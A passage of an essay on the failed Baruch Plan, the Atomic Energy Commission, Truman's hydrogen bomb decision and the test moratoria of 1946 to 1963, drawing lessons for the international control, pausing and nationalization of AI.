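Neither country paused its bomb program during the negotiations. In July the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on a fleet of target ships. Zaidi and Dafoe cite these tests as an example of rivalry between the armed services, but testing more bombs can't have helped the American proposal to abolish them. Truman and Stalin could each have halted their country's bomb-making with a single order, but neither did.

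In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Soviet position then seemed to soften. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had complained that his country appeared to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, who examined Stalin's cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doubts that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and he needed a reasonable-sounding alternative to do that.

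On December 31, 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviets could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote effectively ended its chances. According to Wu's 1972 study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, the Commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet test. Oppenheimer had already lost hope by 1947, when he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations.

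### Could any version have worked?

Several historians of the Soviet program, including Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, emphasize Stalin's choices. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he wanted no foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones.

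Other historians give more weight to the American role. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Gregg Herken and Michael Gordin trace that confidence partly to secrecy. Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and secrecy let him dismiss anyone who disagreed as uninformed. Bush and a colleague had estimated in 1944 that other countries might catch up in about four years. Even Truman didn't know how many bombs he was being asked to give up. The United States had around seven at the end of 1946, and he was shocked when Lilienthal told him the following year how few there were.

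American domestic politics also hurt the chances of international control. Barton Bernstein finds that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into examining the plans for international control. John Lewis Gaddis describes a "growing sense of insecurity" on both sides as they quarreled over Europe and Iran. Historians disagree about how much Soviet espionage contributed. Katherine Sibley thinks it damaged American trust, while Herken doubts that it changed policy much.

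Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on all these historians, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Their most persuasive evidence is that inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to Soviet security. Any sequence of steps would also have favored one side or the other. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have helped. Success would have required something much more drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945, rough military equality, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race. They also caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

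Stalin's commitment to the bomb seems to be the best-supported explanation for the plan's failure, since it predated the plan and could have defeated it on its own. But it doesn't fully excuse the Americans, because they never tested him with an offer to disarm early. In 1948 Oppenheimer called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the answer, but he also faulted Washington for relying on United Nations committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

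The original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would probably have failed as well. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in it. Dropping Baruch's demands about the veto would have removed one excuse for refusing, but Stalin would still have had to admit foreign geologists and engineers while the Americans kept making bombs. Even if he had agreed, the plan would soon have run into trouble, because by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more common than the consultants believed, and controlling every mine was no longer practical.

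### Two lessons for AI

Some people who work on AI find the episode encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the US government seriously proposed giving an international agency powers that no one suggested for any other weapon in the 1940s. They attribute this to the bomb's spectacular effects, the recent experience of a terrible war and energetic lobbying by scientists. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, asks in Summerscales's article whether the world is now "in September 1945, for AI".

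The events of 1946 show that a government will consider radical limits, but the United States gave up very little by considering them. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, when he decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviets. Public support was no firmer. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

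The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. The Soviets didn't test a bomb until more than two years later, which doesn't fit the claim sometimes made that the opportunity closes once a rival catches up. A better moment may have come before the United States had a monopoly to protect. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb and start negotiating. Neither took his advice, and Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded.

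Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) want to revive international control for emerging technologies. They accept that it would greatly limit national sovereignty and that no modern institution comes close to it, but they think the dangers may require something on that scale. To work like the Atomic Development Authority, an AI authority would need a bottleneck as dependable as uranium seemed in 1946, and advanced chips are the usual candidate. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer chips, the AI authority would face the problem the consultants feared if bombs could be made from materials as common as clay or iron.

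Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) draw a more pessimistic lesson. According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan because they saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will reject any AI agreement that appears to do the same. The evidence supports their account of how the Soviets saw the plan, though Stalin might well have refused a fairer one. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. They argue that the superpowers could agree on that treaty because by then each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small.

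On this view, a rival catching up can make an agreement easier to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe partly agree, listing military equality among the things that might have saved international control. But they point to a difference that makes waiting for equality riskier with AI. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security, and a country that is behind can eventually reach that point. They see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage, so a country that fell behind might never be able to bargain as an equal.

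## The arms race under government monopoly, 1946 to 1963

In August 1946, while diplomats argued over the Baruch Plan, Congress gave control of atomic energy at home to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The agency took over the army's bomb project, and the president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The commission's creation is the closest American precedent for nationalizing AI.

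The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the United States and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. Companies could run those plants under contract, but they couldn't own them or make weapons on their own. The Commission could license other uses of atomic energy, but not those that produced fissile material. Since power reactors make plutonium, this effectively ruled out private nuclear power. The Act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making weapons or fissile material, and promised to compensate the patent holders.

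Information came under similar control. "Restricted data" covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Commission couldn't share even industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that international safeguards were working.

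Under the same law, the Commission could make bombs only with the president's "express consent and direction", which he had to renew at least once a year. A president could therefore have stopped production on his own by withholding consent.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and operate reactors under license. The government still owned the fissile material inside them and charged companies for using it. In a war or national emergency declared by Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission could take the material back or run the reactors itself. The Act moved civilian nuclear power from state ownership toward regulation but left the government's monopoly on nuclear weapons in place.

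### The hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet test, in August 1949, set off an argument in Washington over whether to build a much bigger weapon. In the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", an ordinary fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the fusion of its atoms would release far more energy. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger without any obvious limit. Nobody yet knew how to make the design work. In early October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort to build it comparable to the Manhattan Project.

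The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its nine members met on October 29 and 30, and none of them would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and devastate hundreds of square miles.

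Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that a Super "should never be produced". A bomb that size would almost certainly kill vast numbers of civilians, and they feared it might become a weapon of genocide. If the Soviets built one anyway, they argued, the existing American stockpile would be enough to retaliate. They hoped the United States would show that war could have limits by declining to build it.

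The other two, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, so the pledge might not need inspectors.

Pressed on this advice at his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer agreed that the majority had opposed the whole program and not just a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. But the advisers' report also urged the Commission to study building more plants for fissile material and to work harder on bombs for battlefield use, so the advisers weren't asking for a pause in nuclear weapons.

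The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, by then the Commission's chairman, advised against the bomb "at this time" in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum he sent Truman on November 9. Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth gave the same advice. Lilienthal argued that Americans already relied too heavily on atomic weapons for their security. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controls and, if that failed, to build the bomb.

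### The case for going ahead

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman the fullest reply to the scientists. He argued that there was no reason to single out the Super if it could do no more than existing bombs, and that if it was vastly more destructive, its military value was surely decisive. By his figures, it would take about 143 fission bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He conceded that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough to need such a weapon, but he thought it could also destroy fleets, armies and groups of airfields.

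McMahon reasonably doubted assurances that a Soviet Super was a decade away, because the Soviets had tested their first bomb well before Washington expected. He also objected that Fermi and Rabi's pledge would drop the demand for inspection that the United States had made for three years.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Strauss added in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up a weapon on moral grounds.

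Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was now secretary of state, to advise him. The three men met only twice before they took him their recommendation on January 31, 1950. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, described that meeting in The New York Review of Books. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When he was told they could, he said, "we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes, and he didn't read the supporting analysis.

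On paper, Truman's order was fairly modest. In a letter to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) told the Commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that the Commission would "continue its work". His advisers had raised the question of whether a feasibility program would prejudge the larger decisions still to come, in a passage of their recommendation quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. In early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

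The hydrogen bomb is a much clearer test of a single decision point than the Manhattan Project was, because the country was at peace and Truman had the authority to refuse. Most of his Atomic Energy commissioners and their scientific advisers urged him to do so. He went ahead anyway because he expected the Soviets to build the bomb whatever he did.

Very few people took part in the decision. Truman insisted on keeping even the existence of the question secret, and the press barely covered it until mid-January. Bundy notes that George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the country had. Because one person was in charge, he could easily have ordered a halt, but the secrecy meant that few outsiders could argue for one.

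### Would the Soviets have held back?

American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet Union from developing a hydrogen bomb under Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken such restraint for either a trick or a weakness. The Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov describes a September 1945 memo that proposed using an atomic bomb to start fusion. He says that espionage helped the early Soviet work but that many important ideas were independent. Truman's announcement that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb may have sped up the Soviet program, since the Soviet government formally ordered development less than four weeks later, but Soviet physicists had been working on the theory since at least 1946.

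Perhaps the United States could have held back from developing the hydrogen bomb. Its first full hydrogen bomb test, "Mike", came on November 1, 1952, and released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). The Soviets tested their "layer cake" bomb on August 12, 1953. At 400 kilotons it was far weaker, but an airplane could carry it, as *The Soviet Response* points out, while Mike was an enormous experimental installation.

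Those dates make the race look closer than it was. The Soviet layer cake placed fusion fuel in layers inside a fission bomb, which limited its explosive power. The American Mike device used a fission explosion to set off a separate fusion stage, and the Soviets didn't test such a bomb until November 1955. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) therefore puts the American lead at three years, not the usual ten months. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) cautions that the layer cake was still 20 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. But in November 1952 the United States had also tested a 500-kiloton bomb that used fission alone, the kind of weapon Oppenheimer's committee might have hoped for.

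In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, estimated how far the United States might have fallen behind if it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 before developing a hydrogen bomb. If development had then taken as long as it actually did between Truman's decision and the Mike test, the United States would have tested its bomb in April 1956, about five months after the Soviets tested a comparable one. Its fission stockpile would still have been many times larger than theirs.

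Bundy finds York convincing on the technology but not on the politics, because a president who chose to hold back could not easily have survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough. York also had the benefit of hindsight. In 1950 nobody in Washington knew how long the Soviets would take, and the last estimate had been badly wrong.

Bundy thinks the real mistake was to offer Truman only two choices, renouncing the hydrogen bomb or building it. Nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test. The United States could therefore have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, with no inspectors on Soviet soil, and continued its theoretical work in case the Soviets cheated. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea, but no one asked them to develop it. McMahon doubted that distant instruments would detect the distinctive traces of a fusion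 explosion, though all five commissioners believed the United States could detect a first Soviet test. Stalin might well have refused, but the United States would have given up little by making the offer, and it is the best example in the episode of a pause that didn't depend on trusting the Soviets.

### How many bombs

The number of weapons grew even faster than their power. The Defense Department has declassified the American figures below. The Soviet figures are estimates from the Nuclear Notebook, a regular tally by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists.

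| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | about 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |
| Peak | 31,255 (1967) | about 40,000 (1986) |

In 1960 the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and was still adding thousands a year. That buildup is hard to explain as a response to a close rival. Truman had approved a large expansion of the plants that made fissile material, President Dwight Eisenhower saw nuclear weapons as cheaper than large armies, and each of the armed services wanted its own. There was no competition between private bomb makers that could have caused this growth. The law required the president to approve production each year, and presidents always did.

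These numbers count against the idea that a country with a long lead will use it to slow down. American leaders had a lot of room to build fewer bombs in the 1950s but didn't. A large stockpile isn't quite the same as a lead in time, though, because a rival can still catch up in design.

### Stopping the tests

Governments did stop testing for a while. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, code-named Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. Opposition to testing spread well beyond scientists.

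In March 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests. The timing suited him, since his country had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations began on October 31, even though Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission officials wanted to continue. The Soviets carried out two more tests in early November. After that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing without a treaty.

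The negotiations stalled over underground tests. New American data suggested that these were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, so Washington wanted inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow regarded as spying. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

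In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he was ending the moratorium and would resume testing. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The Soviets began testing again on September 1, and in October they set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

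After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three at most, so they left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could check on the others from outside their borders.

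The treaty sharply reduced fallout, but it did much less to restrain the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground. France and China didn't sign. Neither the moratorium nor the treaty limited production. From the end of 1958 to the end of 1960, when neither superpower was testing, the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads to 18,600. A pause on AI training runs that left companies free to make and deploy more copies of existing models might have a similar result.

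### What state ownership contributed

Pause advocates can fairly say that three leaders were able to stop testing because their governments owned all the bombs and test sites. They had no investors to compensate or customers to disappoint. Eisenhower faced opposition from his own weapons establishment, but he could overrule it.

State ownership can't explain why testing stopped when it did, though, because the superpowers owned their test programs throughout this period, as they tested, stopped, started again and finally moved testing underground. Public alarm over fallout, confidence in detection and each side's belief that the other would stop too did change, and these did more than state ownership to bring about a halt. State ownership made a halt simpler to carry out, but a government could also have banned private tests by regulation, if any company had wanted to conduct them.

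Skeptics of nationalization can cite Truman, who overruled the experts who wanted to hold back, although other experts, including Teller and Ernest Lawrence, were urging him to go ahead. Eisenhower chose restraint in 1958, against officials who wanted more tests. Khrushchev's reversal is stronger evidence for the skeptics, because the same authority that let him stop testing without asking anyone let him resume over the objections of one of his best scientists.

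### Did the bomb crowd out nuclear power?

People who favor markets have a different complaint about the Atomic Energy Commission. In *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* (The Hill, 2023), James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, argued that the Commission had put weapons ahead of electricity, which could otherwise have become almost free. He was replying to a suggestion that the government own AI infrastructure and let private companies operate it, much as the Commission did with its plants.

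Erwin is right about the early priorities. The 1946 Act made defense the "paramount objective", and according to the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, the law kept industry from a major role. Companies could not own power reactors until 1954, while the government had a working hydrogen device less than three years after Truman decided to pursue one. This fits the idea that a state project may race toward the capability its sponsors want while civilian uses stall.

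The rest of Erwin's argument is much weaker. Nuclear electricity was never likely to be nearly free, because most of its cost comes from building the plant. The Commission paid for much of the first large American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 and drew on the navy's reactor work. Utilities ordered nearly all of today's plants while the Commission was still in charge, although Erwin credits the agency that took over regulation in 1975 with allowing most of them. In France, a state-owned utility built enough reactors to supply most of the country's electricity. State control delayed private nuclear power in the United States, but it didn't prevent governments from developing nuclear power when they wanted it.

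### One person's decision

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons compares this power with that of the heads of frontier AI companies, such as Altman and Amodei, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She recognizes that the harm would come about differently, through people who misuse the model after its release, but she thinks the comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

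The president's launch authority didn't come from the law that created the state monopoly. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb), the Act put the president between the civilian and military authorities but set no rules for using the weapons. A law nationalizing AI could likewise give the state ownership of the technology without settling who may use it.

Nationalization alone wouldn't solve the problem Gibbons describes, since it could replace several powerful executives with one even more powerful president. She notes that some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Lawmakers could also require a second approval before a dangerous AI model is released, whether a company or the government built it.
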